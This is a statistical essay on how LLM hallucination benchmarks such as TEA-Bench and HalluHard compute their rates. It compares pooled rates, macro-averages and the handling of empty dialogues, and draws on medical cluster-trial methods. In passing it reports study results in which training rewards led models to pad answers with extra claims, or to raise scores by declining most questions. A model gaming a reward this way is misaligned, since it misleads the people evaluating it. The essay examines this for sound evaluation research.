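HalluHard's rates rise from turn to turn in law, research and medicine and fall in coding. Part of the fall in coding could come from counting responses rather than claims. Suppose each function call has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A first response with twelve calls then has a 46 per cent chance of containing an error, and a later one with four calls has an 18.5 per cent chance. The response rate drops by more than half, even though the error rate per call stays at 5 per cent. The rates in the other three domains are shares of claims, so longer responses can't raise them in this way.

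HalluHard's main results average over the three turns, which hides whether the hallucination rate rises or falls. A model with rates of 20, 30 and 40 per cent has the same average as one that stays at 30 per cent. The first model is better for a user with one question but worse for a user with many. The comparison also depends on the number of turns tested. If the first model's rate kept rising by ten points per turn, its average over five turns would be 40 per cent, while the other's would still be 30. Averaging across domains hides more of the change, because the falling rate in coding offsets some of the rise in other domains.

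Calculating a separate rate for each turn avoids these problems if the same conversations supply every turn. This is true in HalluHard, where every conversation has three turns. In TEA-Bench, users can leave when they like, so later turns come only from longer conversations. Emotion-oriented users tend to stay longer, and models state facts less often with them. The hallucinated share could therefore fall in later turns because the mix of users changes, even if the model's behaviour with each type of user stays the same.

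## Why does averaging per dialogue change the result?

TEA-Bench's formula gives a conditional rate of 25 per cent for the four dialogues worked through earlier. Two equally defensible calculations from the same labels give higher rates. The *pooled rate* is 27.3 per cent, because 3 of the model's 11 factual responses across the four dialogues contained hallucinations. The *ratio of averages* divides the average hallucinated share (11.25 per cent) by the average factual share (37.5 per cent), which gives 30 per cent.

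Each figure is an average of the same three per-dialogue rates: 50, 25 and 0 per cent. The figures differ only because the weights differ, not because of labelling or chance.

### Three sets of weights

The table gives each dialogue's weight and, in brackets, its share of the total weight.

| Dialogue | H/F | Macro-average: weight 1 | Pooled rate: weight F | Ratio of averages: weight F/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
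| A | 50% | 1 (33%) | 2 (18%) | 0.5 (33%) |
| B | 25% | 1 (33%) | 8 (73%) | 0.8 (53%) |
| D | 0% | 1 (33%) | 1 (9%) | 0.2 (13%) |
| **Weighted mean** | | **25%** | **27.3%** | **30%** |

Multiplying a dialogue's H/F by F gives H, so weighting by F produces the total number of hallucinated responses divided by the total number of factual ones. Multiplying H/F by F/T gives H/T, so weighting by F/T produces the ratio of averages. Dialogue C has no factual responses, so it affects none of the three figures.

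Each figure is also the probability that a factual response is hallucinated, but the response is picked differently for each. For the pooled rate, we pick one at random from all the factual responses in the test set. For the macro-average, we pick a random dialogue that has factual responses, then pick one of them at random. For the ratio of averages, we pick any dialogue at random and then any response in it, and if that response states no facts, we start again by picking a dialogue. The only factual response in D has a 1 in 3 chance of being picked for the macro-average but only a 1 in 11 chance for the pooled rate.

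The ratio of averages equals the pooled rate if every dialogue has the same number of responses, because weighting by F/T is then the same as weighting by F. It equals the macro-average if every dialogue has the same factual share.

Statisticians who work on medical trials use the same method. *Saturation in G* (2026), a paper on trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment, gives one formula for two averages. Weighting each group by its size gives the average over individuals, and giving every group a weight of 1 gives the average over groups.

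### Where the gap comes from

Let r be a dialogue's conditional rate, H/F, and w its weight. All averages below run over the dialogues with at least one factual response. By definition:

weighted mean of r = average(w × r) / average(w)

covariance(w, r) = average(w × r) − average(w) × average(r)

Solving the second line for average(w × r) and substituting it into the first gives:

weighted mean of r = average(r) + covariance(w, r) / average(w)

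The plain average of r is the macro-average, so the last term is the gap. With w = F and then w = F/T:

pooled rate − macro-average = covariance(F, H/F) / average(F)

ratio of averages − macro-average = covariance(F/T, H/F) / average(F/T)

The pooled rate is therefore higher than the macro-average if dialogues with more factual responses tend to have higher conditional rates, and lower if they tend to have lower ones. *Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials* (Blette, Kahan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same identity for medical trials, with the number of patients in a group in place of F and the treatment effect in place of H/F.

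In the example, F averages 3.67 and H/F averages 25 per cent. Dialogue A has 1.67 fewer factual responses than average and a rate 25 points higher, so the product of these two differences is −41.7. B's rate equals the average, so its product is zero. D has 2.67 fewer factual responses than average and a rate 25 points lower, so its product is +66.7. The three products average 8.33, and dividing that by 3.67 gives 2.27 points, the gap between 25 and 27.27 per cent.

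For the ratio of averages, the covariance between the factual share and the conditional rate is the 2.5 points calculated earlier. Dividing it by the three dialogues' average factual share, 0.5, gives 5 points, which is the gap between 25 and 30 per cent.

Covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so the gap can also be written as:

gap = correlation of w and r × (standard deviation of w / average of w) × standard deviation of r

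In the example, F varies a good deal relative to its average (the middle term is 0.84), but its correlation with the rate is weak, at 0.13. The factual share varies less (0.49), but its correlation with the rate is 0.5, so the ratio of averages ends up further from the macro-average than the pooled rate does. There is no gap if all dialogues have the same weight or the same rate.

The choice can also affect which of two models looks better. Suppose two models have the same two conversations, and each gives eight factual responses in the first and two in the second.

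| Model | Hallucinated, first dialogue | Hallucinated, second dialogue | Macro-average | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 of 8 (50%) | 0 of 2 (0%) | 25% | 40% |
| Y | 2 of 8 (25%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 37.5% | 30% |

X has the better macro-average because it made no errors in the short dialogue, while Y has the better pooled rate because it made fewer errors overall.

### Averaging before or after combining

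A similar ambiguity affects F1, a standard score for classifiers, which are programs that sort items into classes. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of items put into a class that belong there, and recall is the share of the class's items that the program finds. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that researchers use two formulas for macro F1. Some calculate F1 for each class and average the results, while others average precision and recall over the classes and calculate a single F1 from the two averages.

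In one of their examples, a program sorts 10,200 items into two classes and gets only 200 right. All 10,000 errors put items from one class into the other. The class that loses items has a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of about 1 per cent, and the other class has the reverse. Each class therefore has an F1 of about 0.02, and the average of the two F1 scores is also about 0.02. But average precision and average recall are both about 0.505, so the F1 calculated from those averages is about 0.505.

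Opitz and Burst proved that the F1 of averages is never lower than the average of the per-class F1 scores, and that it can be up to 0.5 higher. They also showed that the two formulas can rank classifiers differently. They recommend averaging the per-class scores and ask researchers to at least name the formula they use. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (2024) adds that the F1 of averages is harder to interpret because it multiplies the precision of each class by the recall of every other class.

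That criticism does not apply to the ratio of averages for dialogues, which is an ordinary weighted mean. The macro-average can also be higher or lower than both the ratio of averages and the pooled rate. It is the lowest of the three here, but if the one factual response in dialogue D were hallucinated, it would be the highest at 58.3 per cent, compared with 43.3 for the ratio of averages and 36.4 for the pooled rate.

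### TEA-Bench's table, recalculated

Sui and colleagues publish the average factual share and the average hallucinated share for every configuration, so readers can calculate the ratio of the two. The table compares the published conditional rate with this ratio, which is not in their paper. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Conditional rate, no tools | Ratio of averages, no tools | Conditional rate, tools | Ratio of averages, tools |
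|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.95 | 26.2 | 18.44 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 14.51 | 18.2 | 11.69 | 15.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 64.92 | 72.1 | 21.01 | 26.2 |
| Qwen-plus | 68.81 | 75.4 | 34.89 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.21 | 76.8 | 31.44 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-next-80B | 62.49 | 64.9 | 57.57 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.60 | 54.3 | 34.03 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.76 | 26.2 | 12.45 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.41 | 16.8 | 7.16 | 10.4 |

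The ratio of averages is higher than the conditional rate in all 18 configurations, by between 0.5 and 7.2 points. The gaps between models change more than their order. Without tools, GPT-4o-mini's conditional rate is 3.2 points higher than Qwen3-14B's, yet both have a ratio of averages of 26.2 per cent. Apart from that tie, the nine models keep the same order within each setting. The order can change across settings. Qwen3-8B without tools has a slightly lower conditional rate than GPT-4.1-nano with tools (11.41 against 11.69 per cent) but a higher ratio of averages (16.8 against 15.0 per cent).

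The tie between GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-14B shows a drawback of weights that depend on the model. Their conditional rates are almost identical with action-oriented users (29.99 and 29.92 per cent), but Qwen3-14B's rate is lower with emotion-oriented users (13.59 against 19.91 per cent). Dividing the averages within each user type also puts Qwen3-14B well ahead with emotion-oriented users (14.9 against 20.3 per cent), but slightly behind with action-oriented users (32.8 against 31.2 per cent).

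Qwen3-14B states few facts to emotion-oriented users, so those dialogues make up only 37 per cent of its weight in the ratio of averages, compared with 45 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Qwen3-14B loses its lead because the ratio of averages gives less weight to the dialogues in which it did best.

### Positive covariance or zeros?

The two explanations raised earlier apply here too. The factual share and the conditional rate may have a positive covariance, or the researchers may have scored dialogues without factual responses as zero, which would lower the conditional rate but not the ratio of averages. A positive covariance is plausible. In some dialogues, the model's only factual responses repeat something the user has said, such as the date of a test, which keeps both the share and the rate low. In others, the conversation turns to places to go, and a model that names several cafés gives more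 factual responses and invents more.

The mix of user types does not cause the difference. Action-oriented users receive a larger share of factual responses than emotion-oriented users in all 18 configurations, but their conditional rate is lower in 10 of them. When the two user types are analysed separately, the ratio of averages is still higher than the conditional rate in all 36 cases. Any positive covariance must therefore arise among dialogues with the same type of user.

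The tables for the two user types suggest that dialogues with an empty denominator were counted as zero rather than left out. In all 18 configurations, the overall conditional rate is the midpoint of the rates for action-oriented and emotion-oriented users, allowing for rounding. Leaving out dialogues would normally move the overall rate away from the midpoint, because the type with more dialogues left would count for more. For Qwen3-8B with tools, the two rates are 10.79 and 3.54 per cent, and the published overall rate is 7.16. If each type started with 81 dialogues, leaving out a single emotion-oriented one would have raised the overall rate to 7.19.

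Sui and colleagues trained two models further, and the results fit the same pattern. They report rates separately for the 60 scenarios used in training and the 21 others, and the overall rates match an average of the two groups' rates weighted 60 to 21.

Three explanations remain. Every dialogue may have contained a factual response, the researchers may have averaged the group averages, or they may have scored empty dialogues as zero. The first is hard to believe for Qwen3-8B with tools, which stated facts in only 30 per cent of its responses to emotion-oriented users. The second is possible, but the researchers would have had to weight the groups by number of scenarios in one table and equally in the other. Scoring empty dialogues as zero is the simplest explanation.

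The size of the gap is also consistent with empty dialogues being scored as zero. In the five configurations with a factual share below 60 per cent, where empty dialogues should be most common, the conditional rate is 17 to 32 per cent lower than the ratio of averages. In 11 of the other 13, it is at most 10 per cent lower. These zeros may not explain the whole gap, though. For Qwen3-8B with tools, they could do so only if about 31 per cent of its dialogues had no factual responses. There may well be some positive covariance too.

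### When the size of a group carries information

Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades because their data often come in groups, or *clusters*, such as teeth in a mouth, patients in a hospital or pups in a litter. Responses in a dialogue also form a cluster. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014) uses the term *informative cluster size* for data in which the outcome is associated with the number of members in the cluster, after allowing for other measured characteristics.

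For example, Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014) note in *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* that people with fewer teeth tend to have worse ones. Suppose one patient has 28 teeth, 2 of them decayed, and another has 4 teeth, 3 of them decayed. Of all 32 teeth, 16 per cent are decayed, but the average of the two patients' rates is 41 per cent. A dentist estimating how many fillings to expect needs the total over all teeth, while the average over patients is more useful for studying how patients are faring.

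*Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about treatments. In its fictional trial, three small hospitals have 10 patients each and a treatment effect of 5, and three large ones have 100 patients each and an effect of 1. The average effect is 3 over hospitals and 1.4 over patients. The first figure is the effect for the average hospital and the second is the effect for the average patient, so neither is a biased version of the other.

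Real trials can show such differences too, though usually smaller ones. In *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* (2023), Kahan, Li and colleagues reanalysed a trial of two blood-transfusion policies in six hospitals. For 5 of 17 outcomes, the estimates for the average patient and the average hospital differed by more than 10 per cent. On one measure of health, the estimated benefit was 4.15 points for the average patient and 2.84 for the average hospital. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the trial had only six hospitals and the margins of error were wide.

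The pooled rate weights each dialogue by F, which depends on the length of the conversation and how often the model states facts. Sui and colleagues do not publish F for each dialogue, so readers cannot calculate TEA-Bench's pooled rates from the paper.

Qwen3-235B with tools had a published conditional rate of 12.65 per cent with action-oriented users, 50.24 per cent with emotion-oriented users and 31.44 per cent overall. Its pooled rate would be roughly 36.5 per cent if its dialogues were as long as those in the paper's selected dataset, half of the messages were the model's, and length were otherwise unrelated to hallucination. The pooled rate would be higher because conversations with emotion-oriented users are longer and so contribute more messages.

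### How errors can change the length

The length of a dialogue can reflect the model's errors, just as a patient's number of teeth can reflect the care they receive and a hospital's number of patients can reflect the care it provides. After a hallucination, TEA-Bench's simulated user may end the dialogue or ask for clarification, which could prolong it. A hallucination can therefore increase or decrease T and F.

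Leaving early can push the averages in opposite directions. Suppose a conversation normally has five responses, all of them factual. On half of the topics the model never hallucinates, and on the other half each response has a 50 per cent chance of being hallucinated. If users always stay to the end, the macro-average and the pooled rate are both 25 per cent. Now suppose users leave as soon as they see a hallucination:

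| Users' behaviour | Macro-average | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stay for all five responses | 25% | 25% |
| Leave after the first hallucination | 34.4% | 14.0% |

The model is equally reliable in both rows. The macro-average rises because many difficult conversations end after a single hallucinated response and score 100 per cent. The pooled rate falls because the difficult conversations now contribute an average of about two factual responses each, while the easy ones still contribute five.

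The pooled rate does not always fall when users leave early. If every response on every topic had the same 20 per cent chance of being hallucinated, the pooled rate would stay at 20 per cent, while the macro-average would rise to 36.5 per cent.

Comparing only dialogues of equal length does not solve the problem. Seaman and colleagues describe an experiment in which a toxin causes pregnant mice to lose some of their fetuses. The surviving pups have more space and food, so they tend to be heavier. An analysis that holds litter size constant leaves out this part of the toxin's effect. In the dialogue example, 94 per cent of the conversations that reach a fifth response are about the easy topics. The conditional rate among them averages less than 1 per cent, which would make an unreliable model look excellent.

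An evaluator can avoid missing responses by instructing the simulated user to stay in the conversation. HalluHard's fixed length of three responses also avoids them, but the score then describes conversations that some users would have abandoned.

We don't know whether hallucinations lengthen or shorten TEA-Bench's dialogues, because the paper gives average lengths only for a dataset from which Sui and colleagues excluded dialogues with detected hallucinations.

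### A typical conversation or a typical message

The macro-average is the better choice for questions about a typical dialogue. It takes the share of factual responses that contain hallucinations in each dialogue where the model states at least one fact, then averages those shares. Each of these dialogues counts equally, so long ones don't dominate. If two models both state at least one fact in every dialogue, their averages also weight the scenarios in the same way. This makes the macro-average useful for comparing models on a benchmark whose scenarios were chosen to represent different kinds of trouble.

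Averaging per dialogue gives heavy weight to dialogues with little evidence, so the result is more sensitive to single labels and to users who leave early.

The pooled rate suits questions about a typical message. If a service sends 10,000 factual messages a day and has a pooled rate of 27.3 per cent, about 2,730 of them will contain hallucinations. Using the macro-average of 25 per cent would wrongly give 2,500. An operator planning for corrections or human review needs the pooled rate, as does anyone who considers each unsupported message equally harmful.

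The pooled rate also depends on how long the test conversations are. In TEA-Bench, length depends on a 15-turn limit and on how a language model plays the user, so a pooled rate from the benchmark may not apply to a service with longer or shorter conversations.

Kahan and colleagues draw the same distinction with two medical examples. When a hospital policy aims to reduce deaths, the average over patients matters most, because it gives the effect on the population. When a programme aims to reduce unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions, the average over doctors may also be of interest, because the programme is meant to change doctors' habits. Someone asking how a chatbot treats the people who come to it is in a similar position to researchers studying the doctors.

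Medical researchers have often left this choice unstated. Among the trials examined in *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials*, 11 used methods that can target either average, and none of the 11 clearly specified which. In *CRT-Estimands Framework*, Kahan, Bretz and colleagues (2026) now ask researchers to describe how they weight individuals and clusters. Sui and colleagues do state how they weight dialogues, and give a reason.

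The ratio of averages is a compromise. It gives every conversation equal weight when picking a response, but gives more weight overall to conversations in which the model states facts more often. It suits someone who wants to know how far to trust a factual statement at a random point in a random conversation. Readers can also calculate it from two published averages without access to the dialogues.

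## What should be done with dialogues that contain no factual response?

In dialogue C of the worked example, the model gave six responses and stated no facts. The dialogue's hallucinated share is 0/6, or zero, but its conditional rate is 0/0, which has no single value. The value of 6/2 is 3 because 3 is the only number that gives 6 when multiplied by 2, whereas every number gives 0 when multiplied by 0. A rate of 100 per cent therefore fits dialogue C as well as a rate of 0 does, and more careful labelling would not determine which is correct.

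An evaluator who averages conditional rates has to choose a rule for dialogues with no factual response, or accept the software's default. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, has a setting for the same problem in precision scores. The setting can be 0, 1 or "not a number", and "not a number" leaves the case out of the average. By default, the library records a zero and prints a warning.

### Five rules for one dialogue

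The conditional rates of dialogues A, B and D are 50, 25 and 0 per cent. The result for the whole test set depends on how C is handled.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude C | (50 + 25 + 0) / 3 | 25% |
| Score C as 0% | (50 + 25 + 0 + 0) / 4 | 18.75% |
| Score C as 100% | (50 + 25 + 100 + 0) / 4 | 43.75% |
| Add 1 to every F | (33.3 + 22.2 + 0 + 0) / 4 | 13.9% |
| Pool all responses | 3 / 11 | 27.3% |

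Excluding dialogue C gives the same result as assigning it the average of the other three. The result then covers only dialogues in which the model stated at least one fact.

Scoring C as zero treats a dialogue without factual responses as a perfectly grounded one. The resulting average, 18.75 per cent, is the chance of getting a hallucinated response if we pick a dialogue at random and then pick one of its factual responses at random, if it has any. This is a poor measure of how far to trust the model's factual responses, because the score would improve if more dialogues were like C, even if the model hallucinated just as often in the rest. The hallucinated share, H/T, already gives credit for dialogues without hallucinations and needs no special rule.

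Scoring C as 100 per cent treats the absence of facts as complete failure. That would be absurd if the user wanted sympathy and got it, but it makes more sense in a test where every prompt asks for information.

The two extreme scores give bounds. Whatever value between 0 and 100 per cent an evaluator assigns to C, the average must lie between 18.75 and 43.75 per cent. If r is the average over the non-empty dialogues and e is the share of dialogues that are empty, then:

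lowest average = (1 − e) × r

highest average = (1 − e) × r + e

The distance between the bounds is e, here 25 points. Suppose one model has a rate of 20 per cent with 5 per cent of its dialogues empty, and another has a rate of 30 per cent with 10 per cent empty. The first model's range is 19 to 24 per cent and the second's is 27 to 37 per cent, so the first ranks higher under any scoring of the empty dialogues. If the ranges overlapped, the ranking could depend on the scoring rule. The bounds are not a margin of error, because dialogue C has no true conditional rate to estimate.

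Adding 1 to every F gives a result outside the bounds because it changes the other dialogues too. A's rate falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and B's from 2/8 to 2/9. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary grounded response to each dialogue, which matters most in dialogues with few factual responses. A model whose factual responses were all hallucinated would score 50 per cent if each dialogue had one factual response and 90 per cent if each had nine.

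The imaginary response can be counted as partly hallucinated. Adding 0.25 to every H and 1 to every F assumes a typical rate of 25 per cent. Dialogue C then scores 25 per cent, the others move towards that figure, and the average is 26.0 per cent. This can be a sensible way to steady rates based on one or two responses, but the evaluator has to justify the assumed rate.

Pooling and the ratio of averages need no rule for empty dialogues such as C, because these dialogues don't change either result. But readers can't tell from either figure how many dialogues were empty.

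### When an empty answer is a failure

Researchers who score long answers to single questions faced this choice earlier. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, breaks a biography written by a model into short facts and calculates the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. It averages that share over only the prompts the model answers, so refusals don't affect the score. The paper reports both the score and the percentage of prompts answered.

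VeriScore (Song et al., 2024) extracts only verifiable claims. It averages F1@K, which combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims. F1@K is zero when no claim is supported, so an empty answer scores the same as one in which every claim is wrong.

VeriScore's rule is reasonable for biographies, because someone who asks for one and receives no facts has not got what they asked for, even if an honest refusal is better than a page of invented facts. In an emotional support dialogue, however, the user may not have asked for any facts.

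A zero also means opposite things for precision and hallucination rate. Precision is the share of claims that are supported, so zero is the worst possible result, whereas it is the best possible hallucination rate. A paper that reports only that it "scored empty cases as zero" may have used the harshest rule or the most lenient one, depending on which score it used.

### One model with three very different scores

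Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) show how much the rule can matter in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They reproduced five methods for training language models to make fewer false statements: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. The original results could not be compared because the papers had used different models, training data, test questions and scores.

The researchers first rebuilt each of the five methods in its original set-up, using the released code, data and models where these existed. They then applied all five to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested the results on two sets of short questions and two sets of prompts that call for long answers. The long-answer prompts were 495 requests for biographies and 253 fact-seeking instructions known as Alpaca-Fact. VeriScore extracted the claims from each long answer and checked each claim against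 ten web search results.

None of the five methods reproduced in full, and none improved substantially on the untrained model in the common test. These results are weaker evidence against the methods because the training runs were often much shorter than the originals (about a tenth as long for FactGRPO) and the researchers trained each model only once.

The problem of empty answers was clearest with FAITH, whose training data consist of short answers to quiz-like questions. After training on them, the model wrote biographies averaging 3 words, down from 274, and on Alpaca-Fact it made about 0.1 verifiable claims per answer. Amatya and colleagues gave answers without claims a precision of zero, so FAITH's average precision was 0.101, compared with 0.618 for the model before this training. When they excluded those answers, the average rose to 0.781.

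The average over all answers equals the average over the non-empty ones multiplied by the share of answers that contained a claim. That share is therefore 0.101 / 0.781, or about 13 per cent, which is roughly 32 of the 248 answers in the comparison. The last row of the table below is calculated the same way and is not in the paper.

| Rule for answers without claims | FAITH's average precision | As a rate of unsupported claims |
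|---|---|---|
| Precision of 0 | 0.101 | 89.9% |
| Exclude | 0.781 | 21.9% |
| Precision of 1 | 0.972 | 2.8% |

The untrained model's rate of unsupported claims, on the same scale, is 38.2 per cent. It makes about 29 claims per answer, so few of its answers can be empty, and the choice of rule probably makes little difference to its rate. FAITH is much worse than the untrained model under the first rule and much better under the other two. Pooling the claims would also favour FAITH, since by the paper's rounded averages about 80 per cent of its few claims are supported, against 68 per cent for the untrained model.

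Scoring empty answers as zero is the harshest rule, but it does not reliably penalize very short answers. Under this rule, FAITH still had the highest precision of all six models on the biographies, 0.374, although it made only 0.6 claims per answer. The rule affects only empty answers, and an answer with a single correct claim has a precision of 1.

A rule for empty cases can have side effects when it becomes part of a training signal or a headline score. Part of FactGRPO's training reward is S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims in an answer and T here is the total number of claims. The 1 prevents division by zero, but it also makes the reward favour longer lists of claims at the same precision. One correct claim out of one earns 0.5, while nine out of nine earn 0.9.

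In one example from Amatya and colleagues, the model was asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This part of the reward came to 0.93, which requires at least 13 claims. The added 1 was meant only to prevent a computing error, but it also rewarded longer answers. It is not the only cause of the padding, since the reward also counts claims unrelated to the question, and models trained by other methods padded their answers too.

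KnowRL's accuracy score excludes questions that the model declines to answer. On a set of 500 short questions, the model it was built from declined 10.2 per cent and answered 9 of the remaining 449 correctly, which gave it a score of 2.00 per cent. The released model declined 93.0 per cent and answered 2 of the remaining 35 correctly, so it scored higher, at 5.71 per cent, despite giving fewer correct answers.

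### Did TEA-Bench exclude its empty dialogues?

Sui and colleagues' formula excludes dialogues without factual responses. But their overall conditional rates are halfway between the rates for the two user types, which suggests that they counted these dialogues as zero.

This evidence is stronger when the two rates are further apart. For Qwen3-8B with tools, they differ by more than seven points, so excluding a single dialogue of either type would change the published overall rate. For GPT-4o-mini with tools, they are 18.05 and 18.84 per cent, so several dialogues could be excluded without a visible change in the published overall rate. Allowing for rounding in all three figures, excluding a single emotion-oriented dialogue would visibly change the overall rate in 12 of the 18 configurations.

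Excluding equal numbers of dialogues from both groups would keep the overall rate midway between the two groups' rates. The exclusions are unlikely to have been equal repeatedly across configurations, because models state facts much less often to emotion-oriented users and should have more empty dialogues with them.

The rates for the two models that Sui and colleagues trained further are just as sensitive to excluding a single dialogue. For the trained Qwen3-8B, weighting the rates by the number of scenarios gives 9.74 per cent, compared with the published 9.73. If each scenario had two dialogues, excluding one would have given 9.65 per cent if it came from the 21 new scenarios, or 9.77 if it came from the 60 training scenarios.

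One possible explanation, that there were no empty dialogues to exclude, is unlikely. For Qwen3-8B with tools, 30.19 per cent of responses to emotion-oriented users contained facts, averaged over dialogues. If every response independently had this chance of containing a fact, and every dialogue had seven responses, apparently the maximum, then about 8 per cent of dialogues, or six or seven of the 81, would contain no facts. The chance that none of the 81 was empty would be about one in a thousand. Empty dialogues would be more common if some dialogues were shorter or if they differed in how much they called for facts.

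The most likely explanation is therefore still that empty dialogues were scored as zero. The text and tables are not enough to confirm this, but the evaluation code should show whether it is correct, and the paper links to a public repository.

Excluding empty dialogues could change the scores a little or a lot. If seven of Qwen3-8B's emotion-oriented dialogues were empty and scored as zero, excluding them would raise its rate with those users from 3.54 to 3.9 per cent. The rate could rise to at most 11.5 per cent, slightly above the 10.79 per cent published for action-oriented users. This maximum assumes only 25 non-empty dialogues, the fewest that could produce the published average factual share of 30.19 per cent, since no dialogue can have a share above 100 per cent.

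### When only one of two models states a fact

Comparing two models is harder when a dialogue contains factual responses from only one of them. *It's All Training* (2026), which presents small models trained entirely on synthetic text, drops an item if either model lacks a score for it. The researchers asked each model what it knew about 500 Wikipedia topics. A judge model split the answers into facts and labelled each one as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. Precision is the number of supported facts divided by the total number of supported and contradicted facts, so it is undefined when every fact is inconclusive.

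The precision figures in the paper's main table match pooled counts, which need no rule for topics with no supported or contradicted facts. The statistical test needs a rule because it compares two models topic by topic. It leaves out every topic on which either model has no such facts.

Dropping items in pairs ensures that both models face the same topics, which is better than comparing averages over different sets. With three or more models, however, each comparison may use a different set. In this invented example, a dash marks a dialogue in which the model stated no facts:

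| Dialogue | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | – | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | – |
| 3 | – | 10% | 20% |

X has a lower hallucination rate than Y in the only dialogue in which both state facts. By the same comparison, Y has a lower rate than Z, and Z has a lower rate than X. No ranking is consistent with all three results, and each model's average over the dialogues in which it states facts is 15 per cent. Keeping only the dialogues in which all the models state facts would prevent such cycles, but here no dialogues would remain.

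Whether a dialogue counts as empty also depends on how the labeller treats refusals. *It's All Training* reports a second test on 600 topics outside the training material, in which the largest of the new models declined to answer 401 times. The judge still extracted facts from these refusals, mostly statements about the model's own knowledge. It labelled 1,988 of these facts as supported and 299 as contradicted, a precision of 86.9 per cent, compared with 61.7 per cent when the model attempted an answer. Including the refusals would have raised overall precision to 76.7 per cent, so the researchers reported precision for attempted answers only.

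If a labeller counted "I can't see your calendar" as a grounded fact, a dialogue with no other facts would have a conditional rate of zero. The evaluator would then be scoring dialogues with no factual response as zero without having chosen to.

### Empty clusters in medicine

Medical statisticians distinguish between values that nobody recorded and values that do not exist. If a patient misses an appointment, their blood pressure that day is unknown but real. Seaman and colleagues give three examples of values that do not exist: the cognitive function of someone who has died, the degree of disability of someone who is not disabled, and the health of a tooth that has fallen out. Researchers could set these values to zero, but they often analyse only the people or teeth for which the value exists. A patient with no teeth then counts in neither the average over patients nor the average over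 teeth.

The conditional rate of dialogue C is more like the health of a lost tooth, which doesn't exist, than a blood pressure that nobody recorded. This supports excluding the dialogue. But the absence of a value can be informative. In *Methodological Problems in Multigenerational Epidemiology*, a 2019 seminar talk, Mc Gee discussed a study of whether women exposed to the drug diethylstilbestrol before birth were more likely to have children with ADHD. Children of the same mother form a cluster, and women without children form what Mc Gee called "informatively empty clusters". If the exposure also affects whether women have children, a study of mothers alone misses part of the exposure's effect.

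*Semiparametric marginal methods for clustered data adjusting for informative cluster size* (2022) considers patients whose data come from events such as hospital stays. Patients with no records may have a much lower risk of these events, or none. The paper proposes a method based on inverse probability weighting, which generally gives more weight to observed cases that resemble the missing ones.

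If the four dialogues were weighted this way, the average would depend on which dialogue C most resembles. If C is most like D, which contains a single grounded fact, D counts twice and the average is 18.75 per cent. If C is most like A, A counts twice and the average is 31.25 per cent. An evaluator would need information about the dialogues, such as the user's type and problem, to decide which one C most resembles.

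Another approach is to model the size of each cluster and its outcomes together. *On the Interplay Between Exposure Misclassification and Informative Cluster Size* (2019) describes a model in which each cluster has an unobserved characteristic that can affect both. For dialogues, this characteristic might be how much the conversation concerns practical matters, which could affect both the number of factual responses and how often they are hallucinated. An empty dialogue has no outcomes, but its size of zero is still evidence about that characteristic.

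Seaman and colleagues warn that joint models may describe imaginary complete clusters instead of the observed ones. For dialogue C, both weighting and joint modelling would in effect estimate how often the model would have hallucinated if it had stated facts. An operator who plans to instruct a chatbot to offer a concrete suggestion in every conversation might want that estimate, but it is irrelevant to judging the conversations that took place.

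Cross-validation in machine learning has a similar problem, and there pooling is the better answer. Researchers divide a dataset into parts and test a classifier on each part in turn. If the classifier assigns no items in one part to a rare class, its precision for that class in that part is 0/0. In 2010, Forman and Scholz compared the common ways of calculating F1 across the parts and found that all but one gave biased results, especially for rare classes. The remaining method adds up the correct and incorrect decisions over all the parts and calculates F1 once. Pooling loses nothing here because the parts are arbitrary slices of one dataset. A dialogue is a real conversation with one person, so an evaluator may have good reason to keep it as the unit of measurement.

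The best rule is to exclude dialogues with no factual response from the conditional rate and publish the number excluded for each model. In the worked example, the result would be written as "25 per cent, over three of four dialogues". Readers can then calculate both bounds, which is impossible when an average already contains an unknown number of zeros. Amatya and colleagues similarly recommend reporting claim counts and abstention rates along with the scores for long answers.

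## How can counting only factual responses mislead a comparison between models?

Even when an evaluator gives every model the same scenarios and the same kinds of user, each model's behaviour determines which of its responses count towards the conditional rate, H/F. The conditional rates of two models therefore describe different sets of responses, and one set may contain harder facts than the other.

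Suppose three models each give 100 responses. Some contain easy facts, such as a date the user has just mentioned, and others contain hard ones, such as a park's closing time. The models are equally reliable, and each hallucinates in 5 per cent of its responses with easy facts and 40 per cent of those with hard facts. They differ only in how often they state each kind of fact.

| Model | Responses with easy facts | Responses with hard facts | Hallucinated responses | Hallucinated share | Conditional rate |
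|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 20 | 3 + 8 = 11 | 11% | 13.75% |
| Y | 20 | 20 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 9% | 22.5% |
| Z | 60 | 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3% | 5% |

Y has a higher conditional rate than X, although it hallucinates less often overall and is just as reliable on both easy and hard facts. Its rate is higher because it states fewer of the easy facts that would have brought the rate down. Z has the lowest conditional rate because it never states a hard fact. Y and Z both state fewer facts than X, but the conditional rate goes up for Y and down for Z. We therefore can't correct for the problem by assuming that models that state few facts always look better than they are.

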